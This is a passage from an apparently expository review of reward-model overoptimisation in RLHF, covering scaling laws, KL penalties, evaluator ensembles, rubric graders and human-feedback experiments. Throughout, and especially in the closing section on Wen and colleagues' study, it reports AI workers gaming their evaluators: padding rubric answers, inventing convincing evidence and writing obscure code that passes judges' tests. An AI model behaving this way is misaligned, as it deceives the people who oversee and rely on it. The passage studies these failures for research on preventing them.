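Gao and colleagues wanted to know how far a developer can optimise against an evaluator before the judge's opinion falls. Their simulated judge was a "gold" reward model with six billion parameters. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, of which the researchers kept 10% for testing. They used the rest to train evaluators with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, then optimised against each evaluator and recorded the gold model's scores. With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence, these curves fitted the gold score:

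$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d(\alpha - \beta \log d).$$

The original worker scores zero, and α and β depend on the evaluator. In both cases the gold score rises, peaks and then falls, while the score the evaluator gives keeps rising. The researchers chose the best-of-n curve after seeing results for $n$ up to 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results for $n$ up to 60,000.

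For illustration, take α = 1 and β = 0.25:

| Responses per prompt, $n$ | KL divergence | $d$ | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.4 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 147 | 4.0 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 22,000 | 9.0 | 3.00 | 0.75 |

At $0.001 per evaluator call, choosing among 147 responses costs about 15 cents. Choosing among 22,000 costs $22 and produces a worse response.

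Larger evaluators allowed more optimisation before the gold score declined. In the illustration, halving β would double both the distance to the peak and the gold score there. A larger worker did not overoptimise more. When Gao and colleagues compared workers with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters, the gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both.

More labels also helped, but only above a threshold of about 2,000 comparisons. With fewer, evaluators of every size were barely better than chance. Going through the same 2,000 comparisons four times instead of once reduced the test error only from 0.686 to 0.684, compared with 0.693 for guessing. One pass through 8,000 different comparisons reduced it to 0.655. The threshold may be lower for evaluators based on more capable models than the GPT-3 series used here. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that Gao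 and colleagues found no explicit law for the number of labels, so a developer cannot use their curves to calculate how many verdicts to buy.

The reinforcement-learning curve does suggest how much fresh verdicts could help. Suppose the developer divides training into $k$ equal rounds and trains a new evaluator for each. If α and β stay the same and the distances add up, the final gold score rises by

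$$\beta\, d \log k.$$

Each doubling of the number of rounds therefore adds the same amount, 0.69β$d$, but each new round requires another batch of verdicts. Gao and colleagues did not test this prediction, and they expected it to fail once the rounds became too short.

Methods without a separate reward model have the same problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement-learning curve also fits methods such as DPO, with GPT-4's preferences as the measure of quality. This result is consistent with the loss of general ability that Oh and colleagues saw in some DPO workers trained with a weak judge.

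The simulation probably makes overoptimisation look milder than it would be with human judges. The gold model labelled every pair without noise, and it was built like the evaluators, so they may share errors that the gold score cannot detect. The gold score also cannot detect where a human judge's verdicts differ from what people want. More capable workers might also manipulate an evaluator deliberately, in which case the fitted curves could no longer be accurate.

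### Penalising distance

The most common safeguard is to reduce the worker's reward by a multiple of the KL divergence. This keeps the worker's output close to the kind the evaluator was trained on, where the evaluator's errors should be smaller. In the illustration above, a penalty that stopped the worker at $d = 2$ would give the best possible score. But the developer has to set the penalty without seeing the gold curve. Stopping at $d = 1$ would give a score of 0.75, the same as stopping at $d = 3$.

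Gao and colleagues found that the penalty had the same effect as stopping training early. It did not raise the gold score at a given distance, although they warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that a KL penalty can fail completely if the evaluator's errors are *heavy-tailed*, meaning that the chance of an extreme error falls more slowly than exponentially. Suppose the original worker has a $1/t^2$ chance of producing an output that scores above $t$, and the extreme scores are all errors. It then produces an output that scores above 1,000 once in a million attempts. A worker that produced such outputs 1% of the time would raise its average score by at least 10, with a KL divergence of only 0.08. If it aimed for scores above one million instead, it would need only one such output in 100,000 for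 the same gain, and the divergence would be 0.00015. The penalty would be negligible, and the judge would see almost no change in the worker's outputs.

If the distribution were *light-tailed* instead, with a chance $e^{-t}$ of a score above $t$, gaining 10 points in this way would require a divergence of about 10 at either threshold. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, and quality has no upper limit, the worker keeps improving as the penalty is relaxed.

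They tested two open reward models and found scores that looked light-tailed. They also searched for text strings that one of the models would greatly overrate. The best string they found was so improbable that a worker using it 1% of the time would have a divergence of more than 13 and gain less than 0.03 in average score. However, they doubt errors are independent of quality in practice, and future reward models may have heavier tails.

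A developer can rule out heavy tails by limiting scores to a fixed range, such as 0 to 1. This prevents a few extremely high scores from dominating the average, but the worker can still learn a style that the evaluator slightly overrates every time.

### Several evaluators instead of one

Another remedy is to train several evaluators and distrust outputs on which they disagree. Suppose four evaluators give an output 0 and the fifth gives it 10, while all five give a second output 1. The first output has the higher average (2 against 1), but the second ranks higher if outputs are compared by their lowest score (1 against 0) or by their average minus half the variance (1 against −6).

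Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tested all three rules in a simulation like that of Gao and colleagues. In some runs, they reversed 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement among human annotators. In best-of-n selection with up to 12,500 responses, the two cautious rules showed no overoptimisation. With the reversed labels, these two rules improved the final gold score by around 70% compared with a single evaluator, but the plain average still overoptimised.

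In reinforcement learning, the cautious rules alone reduced overoptimisation, and adding a small KL penalty eliminated it. With a single evaluator, eliminating it required a penalty 20 times as large, and the worker ended up noticeably worse.

These five evaluators started from the same pretrained model, which makes them likely to share errors. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, examined this by pretraining five models from scratch with different random seeds and then fine-tuning each one five times, using human preferences for two of their three tasks. The 25 evaluators for each task and model size were almost equally accurate on ordinary test data. Yet two from different pretraining runs chose different responses from the same 16 more than half the time, so they would steer a worker very differently.

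Ensembles worked better when their evaluators had different pretraining. On summaries, responses chosen by the average score of five such evaluators beat the original worker's 90% of the time, compared with 87% for an ensemble with shared pretraining and 85% for a single evaluator. A larger model trained on the same preferences judged these comparisons. Using a different model that had not seen the preference data revealed more overoptimisation in reinforcement learning, so models closely related to an evaluator are poor choices for checking it.

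Even the more varied ensembles shared some errors. When Eisenstein and colleagues trained a chatbot against one, about half of its answers became lists, compared with only 8% of the answers in the human data. Summaries optimised for quality doubled in length, while those optimised for factual accuracy became shorter and left out numbers. All five evaluators rewarded these changes, so the ensemble gave no warning. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that ensembles measure uncertainty well for borderline cases but underestimate it for outputs far from the training data, where every member may extrapolate in the same wrong direction.

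*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) likewise concludes from earlier work that using different seeds or models does not guarantee different errors under optimisation. It cites an experiment by Gleave and Irving (2022) in which an ensemble's disagreement was only weakly related to its errors, and using disagreement to choose which cases to label worked no better than choosing at random.

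### Consulting a stronger judge during training

A developer can also use selective evaluation during training, sending only unfamiliar cases to a stronger judge. In *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained an eight-billion-parameter Llama model on 6,766 human comparisons to predict which of two responses people would prefer. The stronger judge was DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that is more accurate than the Llama model but much slower.

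The evaluator turns each pair of responses into a list of features, φ, and calculates its uncertainty as

$$u = \sqrt{1 + \lambda\,\phi^\top \Sigma\, \phi},$$

where λ is a scaling factor and Σ is the inverse of an information matrix much like the one used to choose comparisons in active learning. Here, $u$ is large when the pair's features are unlike those in the training data, which is where ensembles tend to be overconfident. If $u$ exceeds a threshold, DeepSeek-R1 compares the two responses, and otherwise the evaluator's prediction stands. The method uses pairs because comparisons fix only the differences between rewards, so a single response's score has no definite value to be uncertain about.

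On RewardBench, a test of agreement with known preferences, the evaluator alone was 87.3% accurate and DeepSeek-R1 92.3%. Sending the most uncertain 24% of cases to DeepSeek-R1 raised accuracy to 90.6%, compared with 88.2% for sending the same number at random. This comparison slightly favours selecting by uncertainty, because the uncertain cases took longer to judge. In the same running time, DeepSeek-R1 could judge a random 42% of cases, which gave 89.1%.

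The gains in training were smaller. Xu and colleagues had the worker write four responses to each prompt and rewarded each response by its average predicted advantage over the other three. On Arena-Hard, a test of difficult open-ended requests, the worker's win rate rose from 24.5% to 28.1% with the evaluator alone. The win rate reached 29.8% when DeepSeek-R1 decided the most uncertain 18% of comparisons, and 28.5% when it decided a similar share chosen at random. With about 6% chosen at random, the win rate was 26.5%, lower than with the evaluator alone, so much of a one- or two-point difference may be random variation between runs. The paper reports results only for the finished workers, which do not show whether routing would prevent a decline in longer training.

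The 18% amounted to 21,363 comparisons. At $50 each, human experts would charge about $1.07 million for them, and training would have to wait for their answers. The researchers also did not train the evaluator on the judge's new verdicts, so it did not improve from them. Training it on them would turn the method into active learning and might reduce the number of cases that need routing later.

### Rubric graders

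Many developers now use an LLM judge with a *rubric*, a list of criteria for a good response to a particular prompt. The judge marks each criterion as met or not met, and the worker's reward is the weighted share of criteria met. A rubric makes the standard explicit and keeps the reward between 0 and 1, but experiments from 2026 found the same rise and fall with rubrics.

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, trained an eight-billion-parameter Qwen model on medical rubrics with GPT-4o mini as the grader. Every 20 steps, GPT-4o mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs at least 20 times as much per word, both graded the Qwen model on a separate medical test. Both scores rose at first, but the score from Claude peaked at 31% around step 240 and then averaged 28% over steps 400 to 600, while the score from GPT-4o mini climbed to 72%. When the researchers repeated the experiment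 with science rubrics, Claude's score fell from 68% to 46%. By then every science response reached the maximum length, and late responses consisted largely of repeated headings and placeholder lists.

Stricter grading would explain why Claude's scores were lower throughout, but not why they fell as GPT-4o mini's rose. Claude's own errors could still have changed as the worker's style changed. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, avoid this ambiguity by giving the grader a known bias, so they can see when the worker begins to exploit it.

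Yang and colleagues address this by leaving out a random 30% to 50% of the criteria at each training step, so that a formula that satisfies one criterion is not rewarded every time. On the science test, leaving out half the criteria reduced the fall from 21.5 points to 16.4. *STAR-GRPO* (2026) instead uses a second, independent assessment to adjust the influence of the rubric reward, which reduced the gap between the training grader and an independent judge by 21%.

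A better grader makes more difference. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-4o mini with the stronger, more expensive GPT-OSS-120B, and checked both against a panel of three leading models. On the original worker's medical responses, GPT-4o mini agreed with the panel on 83% of criteria and GPT-OSS-120B on 92%. During training, the researchers measured how many of the criteria the worker had just begun to receive credit for were rejected by the whole panel. With GPT-4o mini, this share rose from 39% to 65%, so its initial 83% agreement was a poor predictor of its later reliability. With GPT-OSS-120B, the share stayed between 15% and 21%.

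The workers' quality followed the same pattern. On HealthBench, a separate medical test, the worker trained with GPT-4o mini peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The one trained with GPT-OSS-120B was still improving at the end of the run.

The two graders made the same kinds of mistake, though GPT-4o mini made about seven times as many. They gave credit when a response met only part of a criterion, implied something without stating it, or was merely on the right topic. An ensemble of the two would therefore probably still have all three weaknesses.

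Mahmoud and colleagues also found a way to tell when to stop training without consulting the panel. They show the worker the rubric, collect its responses, and measure the probability the worker assigns to those responses without the rubric. This probability rises as the worker learns to meet the rubric without being shown it. In all four of their main runs, it peaked within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score, whereas the training grader's score kept rising until the end of the run or close to it. If this holds more widely, a developer could use it to decide when to pay for a new batch of expert verdicts.

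It would not reveal faults in the rubric itself. Even with a stronger grader, models that graded with the rubric preferred the trained worker, while models that judged the responses without the rubric preferred the original. The trained worker covered more of the listed points, but its responses were less accurate, less concise and less relevant. To find such faults, a developer would need judges to assess some whole responses without using the rubric.

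## Experiments with human judges

Simulated judges let researchers study in detail how an evaluator fails, but a developer needs to know whether the findings hold when people give the verdicts. Several teams have run the cycle with human judges. They have confirmed that overoptimisation happens, but not yet that choosing cases carefully reduces the number of labels needed.

### Comparing clips of behaviour

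In 2017, Christiano and colleagues trained agents on eight simulated robotics tasks and seven Atari video games without showing them the score. Contractors watched pairs of one- to two-second clips and picked the clip in which better things happened. They could also call a tie. If they said they couldn't tell, the researchers discarded the pair. A typical answer took three to five seconds.

The researchers trained three reward models, each on a different random resample of these answers, and trained the worker on the models' average score. To choose the next questions, they drew ten times as many pairs of clips as they needed and sent the contractors the pairs on which the three models' predictions varied most.

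Simulated robots trained on 700 human comparisons per task did nearly as well as robots trained on the true reward. Contractors made 5,500 comparisons for each Atari game, and the results were more mixed. In the driving game Enduro, the agent did better than one trained by the same algorithm on the true score, because the contractors rewarded any progress towards overtaking a car. In Q\*bert, the agent never got past the first level.

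The team also ran the Atari games with a simulated judge that always preferred the clip with the higher score. Often, 5,500 human answers worked about as well as 3,300 simulated ones. The researchers suggest this was because contractors made mistakes, disagreed with each other, and worked at an uneven pace, which left some stages of training with too few labels. Each human result comes from a single run, so the exact ratio is uncertain.

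Each Atari comparison covers 50 steps of play, so 5,500 comparisons cover 275,000 steps, or about 0.55% of the 50 million in a run. The researchers estimated that 5,000 labels took about five hours and would cost $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with $25 for computing. They concluded that further savings on labels would bring diminishing returns. This conclusion holds only when labels are cheap, since 5,500 comparisons at $50 each would cost $275,000.

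The method also worked for behaviour that no score describes. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, which the researchers made themselves in less than an hour.

Longer clips gave the reward model more information per verdict but less per frame. With very short clips, judges spent most of their time working out what was going on, so the researchers used the shortest clips for which judging time grew in proportion to length. An expert who has to read a case file before assessing one paragraph about it also spends time before making any judgement, which favours asking for more than one judgement per file.

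### Reward models that stop learning

Christiano and colleagues also tried collecting all the comparisons at the start of training, using simulated labels. In Pong, the worker sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, and repeated the same sequence of shots in endless volleys. The early clips showed only what an untrained worker does, so the reward model had learned only part of what matters in the game.

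In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) trained a worker and a reward model together on each of nine games, with 6,800 comparisons per game. They then froze the reward model from the best run and used it to train a new worker from scratch. Although the new worker had a fully trained reward model from the start, it did not do significantly better in any game than a worker trained alongside a changing reward model. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, it did far worse, and its predicted reward rose while its game score collapsed.

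The labels covered only the first worker's behaviour. A new worker learns by a different route and can find behaviour that the first one never tried, so no annotator has judged it. When the worker and evaluator train together, the annotator sees clips of a new exploit as soon as the worker uses it often, and the next verdicts can remove the reward for it. Ibarz and colleagues saw scores dip temporarily during joint training, but found persistent exploitation only with frozen reward models. These models had probably learned from simulated labels, because the researchers took each one from the best of several runs, and only one run per game used human labels.

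This supports Christiano's warning that judgements of one system's outputs are much less useful for training another system. A developer can't assume that an evaluator trained on one worker's legal memos is safe for training the next worker.

### When annotators reward the wrong thing

Human annotators in the study by Ibarz and colleagues mislabelled 5% to 10% of comparisons. Adding random errors at that rate to simulated labels made little difference in most games but did serious harm in Montezuma's Revenge. Human labels gave clearly worse results than simulated ones in Breakout and Pong, where the cause was systematic. The annotators cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring, so the worker could sometimes gain by dropping the ball to get an easy hit after the restart.

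In Montezuma's Revenge, the annotators penalised deaths, although the game's score does not, and the worker became passive. Annotators also seemed to favour clips in which the worker explored in particular directions. This trapped workers in repetitive behaviour that made no progress.

A more accurate reward model would not have solved these problems, because it would have reproduced the annotators' preferences. The annotators judged 1.7-second clips and could not see what would happen if the behavior they rewarded became a habit. An expert who grades single paragraphs could make the same mistake by rewarding a careful caveat each time, until the worker writes memos made up mostly of caveats.

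### Summaries and their readers

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, applied the method to language models that summarised Reddit posts in fewer than 48 tokens, or about 35 words. The standard was the researchers' own view of a good summary, but they could not make enough comparisons themselves. They hired readers, who compared 64,832 pairs of summaries. The reward model was therefore a substitute for the readers, who were themselves a cheaper substitute for the researchers.

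An earlier project shows how the first substitution can fail. According to *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models* (Gleave and Irving, 2022), the project's team collected 60,000 comparisons and ended up with a model that copied the opening sentences of each article. The team attributed this to time pressure, since judges could quickly see that a copied sentence was accurate.

Stiennon and colleagues paid readers by the hour, trained them on shared examples, answered their questions in a chat room and dismissed the weakest. Before comparing two summaries, readers wrote down what each seemed to mean without seeing the original post, which brought out ambiguities. On one set of comparisons, readers agreed with researchers 77% of the time (with a standard error of two points) and researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time (four points), so the difference may be due to chance.

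Training on human feedback improved the summaries. Readers preferred the summaries of a feedback-trained model with 1.3 billion parameters to those written by the posts' own authors 61% of the time. The rate was 43% for a model ten times as large that had only learned to imitate human summaries. For a feedback-trained model with 6.7 billion parameters, correcting for summary length lowered the rate by about five points, to about 65%.

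Overoptimisation also showed up in readers' choices. The researchers trained workers against an earlier version of the reward model, using KL penalties of varying strength, and had readers compare the results with the original summaries. Light optimisation improved the summaries. As optimisation grew stronger, readers liked them less while the reward model's predicted preference stayed high, and eventually its scores were negatively correlated with the readers' choices. Gao and colleagues later studied this rise and fall using a simulated judge and fitted curves to it.

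A worker could exploit the reward model's bias towards longer summaries. When readers made small edits to improve summaries, the larger reward model preferred the edited version 83% of the time, almost as often as a separate group of people did (84%). When the edit shortened the summary, the reward model preferred the edited version only 63% of the time, compared with 76% for people.

The reward model was also less reliable on the outputs of better workers. In figures Gleave and Irving collect from the study, the larger model agreed with readers on 71% of comparisons between summaries from a small worker without feedback training, but on only 62% for the large worker trained with feedback. Part of this drop reflects harder comparisons, since the researchers agreed with each other only about 65% of the time on the hardest pairs, which came from a single feedback-trained worker. To tell whether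 a falling agreement rate means that an evaluator has drifted, a developer also needs to check how often judges agree with each other on the same cases.

### More labels or better ones

Stiennon and colleagues varied the number of training comparisons from 8,000 to 64,000. Doubling the number of comparisons raised the reward model's accuracy by about 1.1 percentage points, and doubling the model's size raised it by about 1.8. If the trend for comparisons continued, gaining another 5.5 points would take five more doublings, to about two million comparisons. If experts made them at $50 each, that would cost roughly $100 million. At that price, using a larger evaluator, if one is available, is a cheaper way to improve accuracy than collecting more labels.

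The researchers could also have paid for several opinions on each pair. In a test of this, individual readers agreed with researchers on 72% of comparisons, and the majority of three readers agreed with researchers on 77%. But three opinions cost three times as much as one, so the team usually collected one opinion per pair to cover more pairs.

Discarding doubtful labels did not help either. The reward model learned less from labels that readers gave with low confidence than from confident ones, but leaving them out made it less accurate. Removing the readers who agreed least with the researchers brought no improvement. The disagreements were mostly honest differences over close comparisons, so the finding doesn't justify keeping labels from a judge who consistently applies the wrong standard.

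### Choosing which comparisons people make

Christiano and colleagues tested their selection rule against random choice with simulated labels. The rule helped in about three quarters of the tasks, by Gleave and Irving's count, and worsened results in some of the others. Ibarz and colleagues found that choosing clips by ensemble disagreement did no better than random choice and slowed down training of the reward model, so they chose clips at random.

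Gleave and Irving tested methods for choosing which human judgements to train on. They used the summary comparisons that Stiennon and colleagues had released, a larger collection than the original paper reports. Each method could use human labels for 4,096 of the 92,858 comparisons in the training set. For each label, the method rated how informative 16 random comparisons would be and selected the highest-rated one. The reward model had 417 million parameters, and the researchers repeated each test with five random seeds.

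They tried three selection rules:

- **Uncertainty sampling** picks the comparison for which the predicted preference is closest to 50%.
- **Thompson sampling** picks one member of an ensemble at random and follows that member's highest predicted reward.
- **Maximum variance** picks the comparison on which the ensemble's members disagree most, as Christiano's team had done.

None of the three selection rules did significantly better than random choice. Uncertainty sampling can't distinguish epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty, and many pairs of summaries are close to a tie. The other two rules use an ensemble, which is supposed to separate the two kinds of uncertainty.

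To find out why this failed, Gleave and Irving needed to know the evaluator's true error on every pair. They trained one reward model on all the human labels and treated its predicted probabilities as the truth. They then trained ensembles on a subset of pairs, with labels drawn from those probabilities, and compared the members' disagreement on each pair with the ensemble's actual error. The rank correlation was 0.25 with three members and at most 0.36 with 42, so disagreement explained no more than about 13% of the variation in error.

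With a correlation of only 0.36, disagreement is a weak signal of error. If both follow bell curves, the most contested of 16 random comparisons would have disagreement about 1.8 standard deviations above average, but its expected error would be only about 0.6 above.

The ensemble's average prediction was well calibrated, so summaries it gave a 70% chance of winning won about 70% of the time. But a well-calibrated evaluator may still fail to identify the pairs on which more labels would change its predictions.

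Gleave and Irving suspect that the members of the ensemble were too alike. Each started as a copy of the same pretrained language model, and only its new final layer was set at random. An evaluator that starts from a pretrained model can learn from few labels because it needs to change little, but this also means that evaluators that start from the same model will tend to make the same mistakes. If this is right, fine-tuning and active learning, two ways of reducing the number of labels needed, work against each other.

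Gleave and Irving did not test this explanation by training ensemble members from different pretrained models. Eisenstein and colleagues later trained evaluators this way and found that they disagreed more and made better ensembles for training a worker, but did not use them to choose which comparisons to label. Asghari and colleagues' result is evidence against the explanation, because selection helped even though their 100 small predictors all shared one reward model. However, their judge was simulated, and their method could choose from every pairing of 16 fresh responses to a prompt, whereas Gleave and Irving's could choose only from existing pairs. Gleave and Irving warn that selection may help more when the pool isn't fixed, and that random choice may work unusually well on a task as narrow as summarising.

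### Many judges with different standards

The other test with human labels, in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026), also found no saving, but similar ensemble members cannot be the main reason. Its reward models were small networks for control tasks, with two hidden layers of 64 units, and did not start from a shared language model. The main selection rule was *information gain*. If $M$ plausible evaluators predict probabilities $p_1,\dots,p_M$ that the judge will prefer the first clip, and $\bar p$ is their average, the expected gain from a verdict is

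$$H(\bar p) - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} H(p_m), \qquad H(p) = -p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p).$$

The first term is the total uncertainty about the verdict, and the second is the part that would remain if the developer knew which evaluator was right. The gain is zero when five evaluators all predict 50%, and 0.32 bits when they predict 10%, 20%, 50%, 80% and 90%.

With simulated labels and only 60 comparisons per task, this rule was the only one of three that never did worse than random choice with any of five methods. Simple disagreement, the rule from 2017, sometimes did worse. With labels from a crowd, none of the five methods predicted the preferences well.

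The paper attributes its method's poor results to the annotators' conflicting standards, because the method describes the plausible evaluators with a single bell curve. If half the annotators want a robot to move fast and the other half want it to move smoothly, the curve will settle between the two and describe neither group. Rival methods also did poorly, including ensembles, which do not assume a bell curve. However, all these rival methods assume that a single reward function explains the judgements.

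Conflicting standards may also have affected Gleave and Irving's first experiment, since the readers agreed with each other only 72% of the time. But they can't explain the second, in which one model supplied every label and disagreement still predicted error poorly. The two failures therefore seem to have different causes. A developer with a single expert avoids conflicting standards. One with a panel could fit a separate evaluator for each member, but each evaluator would have fewer labels. Neither study tested these arrangements.

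### Keeping the evaluator current

To keep an evaluator up to date, a developer regularly sends the current worker's outputs to the judge and retrains the evaluator on the answers. The three studies that trained workers did this differently:

| Study | When people gave labels | Labels used for retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano and colleagues, Atari | Throughout training, at a falling rate | The latest 3,000 |
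| Ibarz and colleagues | About every six hours, at a falling rate | All so far |
| Stiennon and colleagues | In large batches between training runs | All so far |

In both Atari studies, the labelling rate fell to about half its initial level after five million steps and to a tenth after 45 million. This schedule produces a reasonable reward model early, then provides fewer labels for updating it as the worker changes. It would work poorly if the worker discovered its most damaging exploit late in training, when few labels are coming in.

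Old labels are useful only while they still reflect the judge's standard and cover the kind of output the evaluator must score. Christiano and colleagues used only the most recent labels so that new ones would have enough influence. If a developer instead adds 5,000 new labels to 60,000 old ones, the new ones make up less than 8% of the total. But discarding old labels wastes money when they cost $50 each, and it might let the worker return to an exploit that those labels had ruled out. A developer could keep all the labels and give recent ones more weight.

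The wait for human judgements limits how quickly relabelling can correct an exploit. In Ibarz and colleagues' experiments with human annotators, the worker took about 1.2 million steps between batches of labels. At that pace, a full run lasted about ten days. A panel that took three weeks to answer would return its first judgements after training had finished, so the developer would have to pause training to wait for each round of judgements.

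Stiennon and colleagues worked in rounds for a different reason, which was to have time to check the labellers' work. The earlier summarising project had collected labels continuously, and its researchers later found that the labellers' idea of quality differed from their own. But working in large batches also left the reward model more out of date between rounds as the summarising model changed.

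Relabelling can also hide a change in the judges. If new verdicts are harsher than old ones, the worker may have got worse or the judges may have become stricter. To distinguish the two, Stiennon and colleagues included in most batches some comparisons between summaries from a fixed early worker and the original human ones. Neither source changed, so a shift in how often judges preferred one to the other would have suggested that the judges had changed, but the rate stayed roughly constant.

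This check is cheap, but it could miss a small shift, because with 200 such comparisons in a batch the 95% margin of error would be about seven percentage points. It would also miss a change in how readers judge a fault that neither source contains, such as a new style that only the trained worker uses.

### Making human work go further

In one version of their method, Ibarz and colleagues recorded an expert playing each game, paired clips of the expert with clips of the barely trained worker, and automatically labelled the expert's clip as better. They tried this only with a simulated judge, adding 1,000 automatic comparisons to the judge's first 500.

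These automatic labels improved results in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, where a worker rarely finds a good move on its own. Without them, training on preferences had seriously harmed performance in Private Eye. The labels made no significant difference in most other games and worsened results in Breakout, where the expert had played badly. Melikidze and colleagues' rule that a larger language model's answer is always better relies on the same kind of assumption, and it produced a poor reward model.

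*Skywork-Reward-V2* combines human and automated labels on a much larger scale, and again most of the improvement came from the small part that people had verified. A developer could test the rule that produces the automatic labels by having an expert check a sample of them. If the expert agreed with only 60% of the sample, the developer would know to drop the rule before it added many errors to the training set.

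Demonstrations also typically halved the human time needed to reach a given score when the worker simply imitated them before training on preferences. In Q\*bert, a worker with demonstrations and about 1,100 comparisons outperformed one with 6,800 comparisons and no demonstrations. For a task such as writing legal memos, a few examples written by the expert may therefore help more, at least at the start, than the verdicts the expert could give in the same time.

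Ibarz and colleagues had less success with semi-supervised learning, the third of Christiano's proposals for reducing the number of human judgements needed. They could use every unjudged frame of play as unlabelled data, but a leading technique for doing so barely reduced the number of labels needed and made training less stable. Reward models built on language models now get much of the benefit that semi-supervised learning was meant to bring, because the language models are pretrained on huge amounts of unjudged text. Gleave and Irving say this pretraining massively reduces the number of comparisons needed.

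## Experiments on tasks the judges cannot fully assess

Some of the annotators' preferences in the Atari games misled the worker, even though anyone could see what was happening on the screen. A long legal memo or a complicated program is harder to judge, because it can look right when it is wrong. An evaluator trained on people's judgements also learns their mistakes, and some kinds of mistake are far more harmful than others.

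### Slips and blind spots

Judges make *random* errors through lapses of attention, and might correct them on a second reading. They make *systematic* errors whenever a case has a feature that misleads them. Suppose two panels of three lawyers assess the same four memos. The lawyers on the first panel occasionally make careless mistakes. Those on the second read carefully but never look up citations.

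| Memo | Correct verdict | First panel | Majority | Second panel | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | Pass | pass, pass, fail | Pass | pass, pass, pass | Pass |
| Sound | Pass | fail, pass, pass | Pass | pass, pass, pass | Pass |
| Misreads the statute | Fail | fail, fail, pass | Fail | fail, fail, fail | Fail |
| Cites an invented case | Fail | pass, fail, fail | Fail | pass, pass, pass | **Pass** |

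The second panel gets 9 of 12 verdicts right, compared with 8 for the first, but its majority is wrong about the last memo. The majority would still be wrong if the panel had a hundred more lawyers with the same habit.

An evaluator can average out random errors even if each memo gets only one verdict. If every verdict has a 10% chance of being wrong, sound memos pass 90% of the time and bad ones 10%, so an evaluator that learns these rates still rewards the worker for writing sound memos. The second panel's errors are systematic, so the evaluator learns that memos citing invented cases pass. Suppose a memo needs a precedent to pass, and the worker can find a real one for 60% of questions. By inventing the rest, it can raise its pass rate from 60% to 100% without writing any more sound memos. Checking the evaluator against a gold set labelled by the same panel would not reveal the problem.

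### Workers that learn to mislead

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether this happens in ordinary training, when nobody is trying to make the worker deceptive. They chose two tasks for which they had a more reliable check than a hurried judge. In the first, the worker chose between two answers to a question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. Several readers without a time limit had already established the correct answer. In the second, the worker wrote a program, which counted as correct if it passed a full set of tests, 34 on average.

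For the questions, the researchers tried two reward models, one trained on people's judgements of such arguments and the other on general preferences from Chatbot Arena. They had too few human judgements of programs to train a reward model for those. People in a pilot study had mostly relied on two or three simple tests of their own, so the researchers instead rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests in the set. This reward correlated with human verdicts at 0.59, nearly as high as the 0.63 between one person's verdicts and another's.

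They then hired 35 experienced readers and 10 students who knew Python to assess outputs from before and after training, without telling them which were which. The readers had three minutes and could consult the passage, while the students had ten minutes and could run the code. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts.

Training barely changed how often the outputs were correct, but it changed people's verdicts considerably:

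| Task and source of reward | Approval | Wrong verdicts | Wrong outputs accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgements of similar arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena preferences | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The last column covers only questions that the worker got wrong both before and after training. In the first row, readers ended up doing worse than chance. The error rate rose for 71% to 90% of individual judges, depending on the set-up, so a few gullible judges can't explain the results.

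The trained worker argued more consistently for its wrong answers and invented more convincing evidence, including statistics. Its wrong programs were harder to read, so the programmers relied more on tests. These programs often passed every test the programmers wrote. One of them passed only 27% of the full set of tests. The untrained worker's program for the same problem passed 58%, but the programmers found its fault because the code was clearly laid out.

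When Wen and colleagues rewarded true correctness instead, accuracy rose and the acceptance of wrong outputs increased much less. This suggests that the cause was the flawed reward rather than reinforcement learning in general. They also tried a detection method that uses a model's internal activity. It had been almost perfect at spotting bad code from a model deliberately trained to write it, but did little better than chance on their worker.

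People could do these tasks given enough time, since readers with no time limit had supplied the answer key. The study did not vary the time limit, so it is unclear how much longer the judges would have needed. But a developer who shortens each assessment to collect more verdicts may also get more systematic error.

Later work found a similar pattern with an automated grader in place of hurried people. In the rubric experiments by Mahmoud and colleagues, GPT-4o mini increasingly gave the worker credit that a panel of stronger models did not. Ye and Benton cite Wen and colleagues' result as an example of overoptimisation, but their own check, which looks for a fall in the judge's opinion, would have missed it because the judges' opinion rose.

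### Improving the judgement before copying it

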